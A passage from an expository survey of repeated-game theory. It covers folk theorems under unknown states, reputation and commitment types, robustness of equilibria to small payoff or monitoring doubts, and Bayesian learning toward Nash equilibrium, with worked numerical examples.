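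They prove a folk theorem for this setting. Sufficiently patient players can get any payoffs in the interior of the set that is feasible and individually rational in each state, as if they had known the state all along. The strategies remain an equilibrium whatever the state is, so the prior doesn't matter. The theorem needs three conditions:

- The set of feasible and individually rational payoffs must have full dimension.
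- There must be a combination of moves at which each player's signals distinguish any two states, even if one other player deviates. Nobody can then stop the others from learning.
- Signals must be correlated. If one player's signals would be unusual in a given state, he must expect the others' signals to be unusual in that state too.

Almost all signal distributions satisfy the last two conditions, provided each player has at least two possible signals.

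With two players, the strategies divide time into blocks. The players collect signals for 2T periods, and then each announces a conclusion about the state. If they agree, they spend the next T² periods on moves suited to that state, then report their signals in detail over 4T periods. If T is 100, the moves suited to the state take up 10,000 of the block's 10,601 periods. Each block starts with fresh signals, so a mistaken conclusion does no lasting harm.

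The hard part is making players report honestly. Because signals are correlated, each player can compare the other's report with his own signals. But a report may look plausible in one state and suspicious in another, and the players don't know the true state. So a player who receives such a report chooses moves for the next block that would hurt the other player only in the state where it looks suspicious. Sugaya and Yamamoto design these punishments so that honesty is optimal in every state and honest players almost never suffer them.

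The honest reports also make the state approximately common knowledge, meaning that each player becomes almost sure of it, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on. Nobody gains a lasting advantage from secrecy here, because each player can learn the state from his own signals. But a player who can prevent another from learning the state may be able to secure substantially more than the minimum that the folk theorem allows.

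## How much can a small chance of being a committed type change the outcome?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last period, two players who know each other's payoffs never cooperate, but in experiments people often cooperate for some time. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about one player can explain this. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 might be a commitment type, a player for whom one fixed way of playing is always best. Here that way of playing is Tit for Tat, which means cooperating in the first period and then copying player 2's previous move. If the game is long enough, an ordinary player 1 will then play Tit for Tat too, until fairly near the end.

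### Why the ordinary type imitates Tit for Tat

We subtract 1 from each of the earlier payoffs, so mutual defection gives each player 0. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Let q be the probability that player 1 is the Tit for Tat type and n the number of periods left. Strategies must be optimal after every history.

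1. If player 1 ever departs from Tit for Tat, player 2 knows that he is ordinary. By the usual backward induction, both then defect until the end and gain nothing more.
2. If player 2 has just defected, the ordinary type defects as well. Cooperating would cost him something now and reveal his type.
3. Player 2 can cooperate until player 1 first defects, and then defect for good. This gains 2n against the Tit for Tat type and loses at most 1 against the ordinary type, so player 2 expects at least 2qn − 1. If he defected in the previous period, he must first win back player 1's cooperation, and he expects at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
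4. Player 2 does no worse if the ordinary type also plays Tit for Tat. A player who does so suffers at most one more one-sided defection than he commits, so his total is within 4 of player 2's. The ordinary type can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 6.
5. If player 2 has just cooperated, the ordinary type gains at most 3 by defecting now, and nothing later. If he cooperates, he loses at most 1 now and expects at least 2q(n − 2) − 6 later. Cooperating is better whenever n is greater than 2 + 5/q.

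If q is 10%, the ordinary type is certain to play Tit for Tat while more than 52 periods remain, so player 2 learns nothing and q stays at 10%. Kreps and colleagues show that the number of periods in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, both players cooperate until at most 53 periods remain, so in a 1,000-period game they cooperate for at least 947 periods. These bounds are loose. If player 2 were certain that he faced Tit for Tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last eight periods, but he would defect only in the last one.

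Player 2 may even know that player 1 is ordinary, as long as player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 then plays Tit for Tat to try to deceive player 2, who pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too.

However, the effect depends on the kind of doubt. If the only doubt is about one player's payoffs in the stage game, both players still defect in every round. If each thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to defecting, they can cooperate in equilibrium, but equilibria without cooperation also exist. Weinstein and Yildiz later showed, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, that richer doubts about stage payoffs can produce any commitment type.

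### At most sixteen surprises

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a patient player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent sees all earlier moves but plays only once, so he behaves like a player 2 who cares only about the present period.

In the same battle of the sexes, players 1 and 2 get payoffs of 3 and 1 from (Top, Left), 1 and 3 from (Bottom, Right), and nothing otherwise. This time there is a 1% chance that player 1 is the stubborn type, who always plays Top. If player 2 expects Top with probability x, his expected payoff is x from Left and 3(1 − x) from Right, so he plays Left whenever x is greater than 3/4.

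Now suppose the ordinary type plays Top in every period. If player 2 gave Top a probability of at most 3/4, seeing it is a surprise. Let μ be his probability for the stubborn type before the move. By Bayes' rule, it becomes μ/x after Top, which is at least 4/3 of what it was. In other periods it can't fall, because the stubborn type always plays Top. After n surprises it is therefore at least

0.01 × (4/3)^n.

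A probability can't exceed 1, so n, the number of surprises, is at most 16. In all other periods player 2 plays Left and player 1 gets 3. In the worst case, all 16 surprises come at the start and player 1 gets 0 from each. With δ = 0.99, he then gets at least 3 × 0.99^16, or about 2.55.

This guarantee holds in every Nash equilibrium because the ordinary type can always imitate the stubborn type. Without the stubborn type, the players could repeat the mixed equilibrium of the stage game forever, and player 1 would get only 3/4. If the stubborn type has a probability of one in a million, there can be at most 48 surprises, so player 1 is guaranteed 1.85 when δ = 0.99 and 2.86 when δ = 0.999. For any positive probability of the stubborn type, the guarantee approaches 3 as player 1 becomes more patient.

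*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents Olivier Gossner's version of the proof, which also covers commitment types who randomize and moves that player 2 observes only with noise. It measures forecasting errors by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what player 2 sees and the probability he gave it. If player 1 behaves like the commitment type, player 2's expected errors over the whole game add up to at most −log μ, where μ is now the prior probability of that type. For a prior of 1%, this is 4.61. In the battle of the sexes, each surprise is an error of at least log(4/3), or 0.288, so the bound is again 16 surprises.

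Committing to a mixed move can be worth more than committing to a pure one, but it takes longer to convince the other player. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, a firm sells to a new customer in each period, and customers choose the product the firm prefers to sell only if they think high effort is likely enough. The firm gets 2 if customers believe it always makes a high effort, and 7/3 if they believe it does so two thirds of the time. Suppose customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm is committed to its level of effort. A firm that always makes a high effort then goes through at most 6 periods in which customers don't choose its preferred product. A firm that makes a high effort two thirds of the time may have to go through about 81 such periods on average, because its behaviour is harder to tell from that of a less reliable firm.

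The argument fails if player 2 can avoid learning. For example, if customers see the firm's effort only when they buy, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns nothing, even though it might be a type that always exerts high effort.

Noise also limits how long a reputation can last. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that if player 1 is ordinary and player 2 sees only noisy signals of his moves, player 2 eventually becomes almost certain that he is ordinary. The result requires that the signals be informative enough and that an ordinary player 1 would want to depart from the committed move once player 2 trusted him to play it. An occasional departure is hard to notice, but player 2 can infer player 1's type from the signals over time. The payoff guarantee still holds, because a patient player's reputation can last long enough to provide most of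 his discounted payoff.

### What a patient opponent might fear

A player 2 with a future may ignore his best reply even if he is certain of player 1's next move. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with an example adapted from Klaus Schmidt:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

With probability 0.8 player 1 is ordinary, with probability 0.1 he is a type who always plays Top, and with probability 0.1 he is a punishing type. On the equilibrium path, player 1 always plays Top and player 2 alternates between Left and Right. If player 2 departs from this path, the punishing type plays Bottom forever. If both players are patient, player 1 gets about 1.5 and player 2 about 9.5.

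If player 2 knew that player 1 would keep playing Top, he could get 10 per period by always playing Left. He can find out only by departing from the path, which gives him 10 per period with probability 0.9 and at most 1 with probability 0.1, so his expected payoff is at most 9.1 per period. All three types behave the same way on the path, so he never learns which one he faces. The ordinary type can't reassure him by playing Top, because the punishing type also plays Top.

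We can therefore limit only the number of periods in which a long-lived player 2 expects less than he can guarantee himself. This is why player 1's guarantee in the battle of the sexes is 9/4 instead of 3 when player 2 is long-lived and player 1 is far more patient.

### When player 2 has nothing left to lose

Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, identified games in which fear of punishment can't stop player 1's reputation from influencing player 2. In these games, the pure move that player 1 would most like to commit to also holds player 2 to the lowest payoff player 1 can impose, so no punishment for giving the best reply to it could leave player 2 worse off.

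For example, an established shop may face a new potential competitor each period. If the competitor stays out, the shop gets 5 and the competitor gets 0. If he enters, both get 2 if the shop accepts the entry and −1 if it starts a price war. A competitor who is present for only one period enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most 2/3. Each time a competitor enters and the shop fights, the probability that the shop is the type that always fights therefore rises by a factor of at least 1.5. If that probability starts at 1%, this can happen at most 11 times, because a probability can't exceed 1.

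A long-lived competitor may accept a fight now because he hopes the shop will give in later. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9. He can secure 0 by staying out, so he enters only if he sees a chance of at least about 4% that the shop will give in within the next 45 periods. If the shop fights throughout those periods, his posterior probability that it is committed to fighting rises by a factor of at least 1.04. Starting from a prior of 1%, the posterior can rise this much at most 113 times, so he enters in at most 113 × 45 = 5,085 periods. The count is crude, but it shows why the theorem requires player 1 to be much more patient than player 2. The resulting bound on the shop's payoff is worthless if the shop's discount factor is 0.999, but guarantees it at least 4.7 if the discount factor is 0.99999.

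The prisoner's dilemma also has conflicting interests, since a player who could commit to a pure move would choose to defect. Here the theorem guarantees player 1 only the payoff from mutual defection, which he could secure anyway. In other games, player 1 benefits from a different reputation than the one he would most like to have. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which player 1 would get 3 if player 2 believed he would always play Top. A type who always plays Top guarantees him nothing useful, but one who always plays Bottom guarantees him almost 2, because Bottom holds player 2 to his minimum.

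### The merging argument

Sorin (1999), in *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, derives all these bounds from a property of forecasts called merging. Let Q be the true probability distribution of play when player 1 imitates a commitment type, and let P be player 2's forecast. If the prior gives that type probability ρ, then P = ρQ + (1 − ρ)Q′ for some other distribution Q′. Merging means that as player 2 observes more moves, his forecasts under P approach those under Q.

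This is because, as in the zero-sum game, player 2's posterior probability that player 1 is the commitment type can't keep moving much. Its average change in each period is proportional to the posterior multiplied by player 2's forecasting error, so large errors can continue only if the posterior becomes very small. That is unlikely when player 1 behaves like the commitment type. For instance, the probability that the posterior ever falls to a tenth of the prior is then at most 1/10.

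Sorin then proceeds in three steps:

1. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is a best reply, which gives a lower bound on his payoff under his own forecast P.
2. By merging, nearly the same bound holds under Q in all but a limited number of periods.
3. Player 1's guarantee is the lowest payoff he can get from the commitment type's behaviour when player 2's payoff satisfies this bound.

For undiscounted games, the argument relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that forecasts of the entire future converge. For discounted games, it relies on a bound on forecasting errors like the one Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992. The same method gives a short proof of Shalev's result for games with known own payoffs. It also explains why uncertainty about player 1's payoffs leads to the same guarantee of 9/4 in the battle of the sexes as uncertainty about his strategy.

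The guarantees differ because merging applies only to what player 2 will actually observe. He may still be wrong about how player 1 would react to a move that he never makes. This doesn't matter to an opponent who plays only once, but it can matter a great deal to a long-lived one. Sorin compares the best guarantees in this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
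| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Against opponents who play once, a reputation for playing Top earns player 1 a payoff of 1, because they reply with Right. A long-lived player 2 can secure only 2 on average. He may therefore play Middle half the time and Right half the time, which leaves player 1 with 1/2. But player 1 can get almost 3 if player 2 learns that he must play Left in two of every three periods and Right in the third. Player 2 then gets only the 2 he can secure, so player 1 can't demand more.

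There are two ways to teach player 2 this pattern. Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas introduced a commitment type who follows the pattern and punishes player 2's nth departure for n periods. A patient player 2 who kept departing would face longer and longer punishments, so he eventually complies. The second way is for player 1 to observe player 2's moves with noise. Player 1 then sometimes punishes departures that never happened, so player 2 can learn how he punishes without departing. Both methods need a patient player 2, a far more patient player 1, and a prior that includes the right commitment type. Mailath and Samuelson doubt that this last assumption is as natural for elaborate types as for a type who always makes the same move.

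### Equally patient players

If both players are equally patient, the ordinary type in the battle of the sexes can get as little as about 3/4, as we saw in the last section. Reputation can work better in games of common interest, where one outcome is the best for both players. Aumann and Sorin found in 1989 that if such a game is long and each player thinks the other may be following some simple strategy with a short memory, all pure-strategy equilibria give payoffs close to those of the best outcome.

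Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, gives an example. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that number, and otherwise each loses 500. There is a small chance that a player can choose only one number, which could be any of them. Suppose both expect to play 5 in all 20 rounds, for a total of 100 each. If player 1 always plays 100 instead, player 2 concludes after the first round that player 1 can't play anything else, and plays 100 from then on. Player 1 then gets −500 + 19 × 100 = 1,400, so always playing 5 is not an equilibrium. The same calculation rules out always playing any other number below 70. With 200 rounds, the threshold rises to 97.

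This works because a single unexpected move convinces player 2 that player 1 is the committed type. If the ordinary type sometimes makes the same move in equilibrium, player 2 learns more slowly, and player 1 may have to wait a long time for his reward. In 1997 Cripps and Thomas showed that an equally patient player 2 can then keep player 1's payoff close to his minimum in many common-interest games if the committed type is rare enough. Rasmusen finds that doubts of this kind can reduce efficiency in the battle of the sexes, where they eliminate the pure-strategy equilibria.

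Stronger results hold when interests conflict more sharply. In *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) study games where player 1 has a move to which player 2's best reply gives player 1 the highest payoff compatible with player 2's individual rationality, and gives player 2 only his minimum. If player 1 may be committed to this move, his payoff approaches that maximum as the players become more patient. Jimmy Chan had earlier proved a reputation result for games where the committed move is also the ordinary type's best move whatever player 2 does. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci later proved results for games where the players move in turn.

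The bargaining game between a union and a firm shows how sensitive such results can be to small changes in the committed type's payoffs. In Pęski's model, the strong firm's payoffs are a mixture of the normal firm's payoffs, with weight x, and those of a firm committed to playing Tough. If x is 0, the 2005 theorem applies, and patience brings the normal firm's payoff close to 4 for any prior that gives the strong firm positive probability. If x is positive, as in our earlier example with x = 0.02, the union can hold the normal firm to 0 when the strong type is rare enough. From Pęski's differential equation, we can calculate that the strong type's probability must be below about 55% for x = 0.02, 20% for x = 0.001 and 9% for x = 0.0001. The reputation result therefore returns as x approaches 0 with the prior fixed. But for any fixed x above 0, it fails when the strong type's probability is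 small enough, which is the case reputation theory was developed to study.

### Do people build reputations?

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the theory in 1988 with a lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender saw how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. In one version, a lender got 10 by refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid it and −100 if he defaulted. An ordinary borrower got 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting, but a known fraction of borrowers got nothing by defaulting, so had no reason to default. A lender should lend only if he thinks the chance of repayment is at least 79% (110/140). The theory therefore predicts that ordinary borrowers will repay at first, so that later lenders will lend, and start to default towards the end.

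Subjects behaved roughly this way, but lenders trusted borrowers more than the announced odds justified. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders expected about 17% of ordinary borrowers to be honest. This assumption improves the fit but makes the theory harder to refute, because the experimenters estimated the 17% from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, directly varied subjects' doubt about their partner's type. Some subjects played 20 games of 10 rounds, with a new partner for each game. Others changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation. Another group played 10-round games with a 50% chance of facing a computer that played Tit for Tat. Subjects responded to these changes largely as the theory predicts, though some also seemed to cooperate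 out of altruism.

Reputation effects may also arise without the precise Bayesian reasoning that the theorems assume. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho analysed 28 experimental sessions of lending and market-entry games. In their model, short-lived players learn from past results, and some long-lived players anticipate this and teach them what to expect. The model fitted the data much better than standard equilibrium models, and the estimates suggested that most long-lived players taught in this way.

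## Does cooperation survive slight doubts about payoffs or about past moves?

A small chance that player 1 is a commitment type matters because his type lasts for the whole game, so player 2 can keep learning about it. Other doubts concern a single period. A player may suspect that today's payoffs are unusual, or that his partner's record of yesterday's moves differs slightly from his own. Stephen Morris and several co-authors studied when such doubts can destroy an equilibrium even though they are almost certainly unfounded.

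### How a remote possibility spreads

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) compare a one-shot game with known payoffs to all nearby games. A nearby game has the same players and moves, and with probability 1 − ε every player knows that his own payoffs are those of the original game. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, once ε is small enough, every nearby game has an equilibrium that produces each combination of moves with almost the same probability as the original.

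Their later survey, Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, uses this coordination game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, and both players prefer (A, A), but a slight doubt about payoffs can destroy it. Suppose that before the game player 2 sends player 1 a message, player 1 replies, and they keep replying to each other until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost. The payoffs are those in the table unless player 1 receives exactly 50 messages, in which case B is his best move whatever player 2 does. The probability of this is only about six in a million, yet neither player plays A in equilibrium, however many messages he has received.

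1. If player 1 has received 50 messages, he plays B.
2. Suppose player 2 has received 49. Either his last message got lost, or player 1 received it as his 50th and the reply got lost. The second case has probability 0.09/0.19, or 47%. Player 2 therefore expects at most 0.53 − 2 × 0.47 = −0.41 from A, so he plays B.
3. Suppose player 1 has received 49. By the same calculation, there is a 47% chance that player 2 has also received 49 and will play B, so player 1 plays B too.
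4. The argument continues down to players who have received no messages. A similar one covers players who have received more than 50.

A player 1 who has received ten messages knows that both players' payoffs are normal, and he knows that player 2 knows this. He reaches the exception only after 80 steps of the form "player 2 may think that I may think that…". Game theorists call such beliefs about beliefs higher-order beliefs. The example is a variation on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game.

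### Which equilibrium passes the test

Whether a doubt spreads depends on how sure each player needs to be of the other's move. A pair of moves is p-dominant, for p = (p₁, p₂), if each player i's move is a best reply whenever he thinks the other player will make the other move in the pair with probability at least pᵢ. Kajii and Morris prove that the pair is robust if p₁ + p₂ is less than 1.

In the coordination game, a player who expects the other to play A with probability x gets x − 2(1 − x) from A and 0 from B. He is willing to play A only if x is at least 2/3, so the two players' thresholds for (A, A) add up to 4/3. He is willing to play B if he expects B with probability at least 1/3, so the thresholds for (B, B) add up to 2/3. The robust equilibrium is therefore (B, B), which is worse for both players than (A, A).

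The condition comes from how doubt spreads. Suppose both players mean to play B, and abnormal payoffs, which may make a player choose A, have probability ε. A normal player gives up B only if he thinks the other will play it with probability below 1/3. When he does, the other has already given it up more than two thirds of the time. Each round of departures therefore adds at most half as much probability as the round that caused it, so the total probability of a departure from (B, B) is at most ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε. The general bound in Oyama's lecture slides, *Robustness to Incomplete Information* (2023), gives the same figure. If payoffs are normal 99% of the time, some equilibrium has the players choosing (B, B) at least 98% of the time.

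With A, a player may give up once the other gives up more than a third of the time. Each round can then add as much as twice the probability added by the previous round, so a tiny doubt can spread to everyone. When the two thresholds differ, the growth factors are p₁/(1 − p₁) and p₂/(1 − p₂), and their product is below 1 exactly when p₁ + p₂ is below 1.

Almost every game with two players and two moves each has exactly one robust equilibrium, but larger games may have none. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players sit in a circle, and each chooses Heads, Tails or a safe option. Each wants to play the opposite of his predecessor's Heads or Tails, or to play safe if his predecessor does. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and each player strictly prefers to do so. But if one player may be bound to choose Heads, the next has reason to choose Tails, the one after that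 Heads, and so on round the circle.

The test is demanding because an equilibrium must survive every kind of doubt, including elaborate kinds like those created by the exchange of messages. If the players' information about payoffs were independent, every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers his move to the alternatives would pass, including (A, A). The messages can make an equilibrium fail because each player can infer something about what the other has seen from his own information.

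### Fresh doubts in every period

*Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2011) applies this test to repeated games with discounting. Chance draws new doubts about payoffs in every period, independently of the past. With probability at least 1 − ε, each player knows that his payoffs in that period are within a small distance of those of the original game. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for small enough ε, every such game has an equilibrium that very probably leads to the same moves after every public history.

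Checking every sequence of doubts directly would be hard, but their one-shot robustness principle reduces the problem to single periods. After any history, we can treat the present period as a one-shot game by adding to each payoff the discounted value of the play that follows. The equilibrium is robust if and only if its prescribed moves are robust in all of these one-shot games, with the same minimum margin in each.

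In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. When players have no doubts about payoffs or past moves, grim trigger (cooperating until someone defects, then defecting for ever) is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. If δ is 0.4, cooperating for ever is worth a total of 2/0.6 = 3.33, while a player who defects gets 3 now and nothing later.

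This leaves a player with little reason to cooperate unless he trusts the other to do the same. He gains 0.33 by cooperating if the other cooperates and loses 1 if the other defects, so he must be at least 75% sure that the other will cooperate. Grim trigger fails the test because the two players' thresholds add up to 150%, which is more than 100%. It passes only if δ is above 1/2.

Permanent mutual defection is a poor punishment here because it also hurts the player who kept cooperating. Selective punishment is aimed only at the defector. In the simplest version, a player who defects alone must cooperate in the next period while the other defects, after which both return to cooperation. If both defect at once, they defect for ever. With δ = 0.4, a player's total payoffs in a cooperative period are:

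| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger: cooperate** | 3.33 | −1 |
| **Grim trigger: defect** | 3 | 0 |
| **Selective punishment: cooperate** | 3.33 | 0.73 |
| **Selective punishment: defect** | 3.13 | 0 |

With selective punishment, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, because a player who is cheated can expect compensation. He no longer has to guess what the other believes, so small doubts don't grow into a reason to defect. The defector also accepts his punishment. Cooperating for that one period gives him a total of 0.33, while refusing gives him 0.13 because the punishment starts again.

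For the general conditions, we scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets b and a lone cooperator gets −c. Chassang and Takahashi find that

- grim trigger is an equilibrium without doubts if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1;
- grim trigger is robust if δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c;
- selective punishment, with a suitable length, is robust if δ/(1 − δ) is greater than both b − 1 and c.

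Our example has b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, so the thresholds for δ are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3. Without doubts, the loss c doesn't affect the threshold for grim trigger, because nobody expects to cooperate alone. With doubts, players may defect out of fear as well as greed, which can reverse the usual predictions. Suppose two firms in a joint venture become more dependent on each other, which makes it less profitable to leave and even more costly to be left behind. This makes cooperation under grim trigger easier to sustain without doubts but harder with them.

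More elaborate strategies can sometimes sustain cooperation where selective punishment can't. This depends on whether the game without doubts has any equilibrium in which, after some history, one player cooperates while the other defects. If it does, then apart from borderline cases nearly all equilibrium payoffs are robust. If it doesn't, the only robust equilibrium is permanent defection. For example, suppose that a lone cooperator in our game loses 2 instead of 1. If the other player is to get at least 0 afterwards, the cooperator can average at most 2.5 from tomorrow on. Today that is worth 0.4 × 2.5/0.6 = 1.67, which is less than the 2 he loses. So no cooperation is robust at δ = 0.4, although grim trigger is still an equilibrium when there are no doubts.

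Chassang and Takahashi prove a folk theorem showing that, if players are patient enough, robust equilibria can give them any payoffs in the interior of the feasible and individually rational set. Each player's minimum in this set is the most he can get when the others punish him with pure moves. The theorem also covers games in which players see only a noisy public outcome of their moves, provided that the outcome distributions for different combinations of moves are linearly independent, so that players can tell every combination apart statistically. An earlier folk theorem by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin has a weaker condition because ordinary equilibria only have to deter one player at a time, whereas a robust equilibrium must also control what happens after both players depart from it.

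The stronger condition matters, as shown by a counterexample with four combinations of moves but only three public outcomes. The earlier condition holds there for all pure moves, and the payoffs (1, 0) are feasible and give neither player less than his minimum. But in any robust equilibrium, player 1's average payoff exceeds player 2's by at most 1/2, which rules out (1, 0).

### Why these doubts don't create reputations

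In the last section, a 10% chance of a Tit for Tat type led players to cooperate through most of a long but finite prisoner's dilemma. Under the doubts in this section, permanent defection remains an equilibrium. If both players expect defection for ever, each does better by defecting today whatever the other does today, so this equilibrium passes the test for every δ.

The two cases differ in what players can learn from a surprising move. Cooperation today can be a sign of a lasting Tit for Tat type, who will also cooperate tomorrow. When payoffs are drawn at random each period, independently of earlier draws, an unusual move today gives no information about tomorrow's payoffs, so players cannot build a reputation. Doubts then spread within a single period, through what each player thinks the other believes, and can only undermine what the players had planned to do.

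Chassang and Takahashi show that their results still hold if payoff shocks persist from one period to the next, as long as private information about the shocks soon loses its value. The results fail if a player can keep such information private for a long time, because he then resembles a player with a lasting type.

### When players remember the past differently

All these strategies rely on the players agreeing about what has happened. In *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2002) asked what happens if the players' records differ slightly. The payoffs are now certain, and each player's private information is his own record.

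In the paper's main example, two partners each choose whether to work or shirk, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as above. Neither sees the other's choice, but after each period both see whether the result was good or bad. Suppose a good result has probability 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one works and 0.4 if neither does, and δ is 0.9. We can compare two strategies.

- **Grim trigger:** work until the first bad result, then shirk for ever. The average discounted payoff is 1.05.
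- **One-period memory:** work in the first period and after every good result, and shirk after every bad one. The average discounted payoff is 1.67.

If both partners see the same result, both strategies are equilibria. Suppose instead that each partner receives his own report of the result, and the two reports almost always agree. Each partner is then nearly certain that the other got the same report.

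Grim trigger is now no longer an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 gets a bad report and starts to shirk, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that player 2 got a good report and is still working. Player 1 then gets 27 good reports in a row. While he shirks, a good report has probability 0.5 if player 2 is working and 0.4 if player 2 is shirking, so each one multiplies the odds that player 2 is still working by 5/4. By the end of the run, the probability that player 2 is still working is about 29%. Player 1 would do better to start working again once it exceeds 26%, but grim trigger requires him to keep shirking.

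More accurate reports delay this moment but don't prevent it, because a long enough run of good reports can overcome any initial confidence. Such runs are extremely rare, though. If both partners are shirking, the chance of 27 good reports in a row is less than one in 50 billion. Grim trigger therefore remains nearly optimal on average, but it is not an exact equilibrium, which would allow no profitable deviation after any history that can occur.

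The strategy with one-period memory survives a small chance that the partners' reports differ. Whatever happened earlier, a partner who has just received a good report is almost certain that the other has too and will therefore work. Working then gives him 1.67 and shirking 1.64, so a small enough chance of disagreement doesn't change his choice. After a bad report he also strictly prefers to follow the strategy. If the reports differ, the partners fail to coordinate only until their reports next agree.

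*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) generalizes both results. If players' moves depend only on a fixed number of the most recent results, and each player strictly prefers to follow his strategy, then the equilibrium survives any small enough differences between their records. If an early result can affect behaviour for ever, the equilibrium generally fails once the private reports are varied enough.

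Whether grim trigger survives can depend on how many kinds of report are possible. Suppose that a good result were less likely when one partner works than when neither does. If player 1 was shirking, he would then take a good report as confirmation that player 2 was shirking too. If reports could only be good or bad, grim trigger would survive. But player 1 might receive two kinds of good report, one of which is more likely if player 2 is working. A long run of those reports would again convince him that player 2 was still working.

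These results concern particular strategies and don't show that cooperation is impossible. Mailath and Olszewski (2011), in *Folk theorems with bounded recall under (almost) perfect monitoring*, prove a folk theorem for strategies with bounded memory when players see each other's moves, and extend it to records that are almost perfect and almost public. Their proof replaces a flawed one in the 2002 paper. When records are noisier, nobody knows in general how much players lose by relying on bounded memory, though in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma the loss is large if both players must always behave alike. Other folk theorems for private records use belief-free equilibria or variations on them, in which players randomize and are often indifferent between their moves. Mailath and Morris suggest that players talk openly about what they have seen to help them coordinate again.

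When records are private, it is hard to check whether even simple strategies form an equilibrium, because each of infinitely many histories may lead to a different belief about what the other player will do. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) shows that for strategies with finitely many internal states, it is enough to check the most extreme beliefs a player can hold in each state, and gives a method for computing these beliefs. The paper applies this method to two firms that set prices secretly and punish suspected undercutting with price wars. Strategies with one-period price wars are more robust to private records than those with two-period price wars.

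## When does Bayesian updating lead the players to an equilibrium?

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's actual strategy. The players therefore predict each other correctly from the start, but the definition doesn't explain how. Suppose instead that each player starts with an opinion about how the other will play, chooses a best reply to this opinion, and revises the opinion by Bayes' rule as he sees the other's moves. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players end up close to equilibrium play, provided that neither has ruled out what actually happens.

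### Beliefs about strategies

A strategy belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game. In earlier sections, player 2 was unsure of the state but knew how each type of player 1 would play, so he could work out what a move revealed about the state. Now he can only guess how player 1 will play.

For example, suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 plays Left with some fixed probability in every period, and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If player 2 has played Left in 7 of the first 10 periods, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3 that he will play Left next. Player 1 would make the same forecasts if he were certain that player 2 followed the rule "after n periods with m Lefts, play Left with probability (m + 1)/(n + 2)". As the survey *Belief Learning* explains, a theorem by Harold Kuhn implies that we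 can always replace a strategy belief with a single strategy in this way. So a player's belief and his own strategy together give a probability to every possible course of the game.

### The theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to discounted repeated games with finitely many moves. It assumes that:

1. Each player knows his own payoffs and sees all moves.
2. Each player's strategy is a best reply, in the repeated game, to his strategy belief.
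3. If the real strategies give positive probability to some set of infinite sequences of moves, each player's forecast does too.

Then, for every ε > 0, there is with probability 1 a period T after which play stays close to equilibrium play. More exactly, at every later period some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game gives every event in the rest of the game a probability within ε of its probability under the players' actual strategies. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The players need not know each other's payoffs or even think that the other is choosing a best reply.

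Condition 3 is called absolute continuity. The simplest way to satisfy it is with a grain of truth, meaning that each player's belief gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Absolute continuity is weaker because it concerns only the moves that players make. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is certain that the other uses grim trigger, while both actually cooperate unconditionally. Neither belief contains a grain of truth, but both players correctly predict that they will cooperate forever, so absolute continuity holds.

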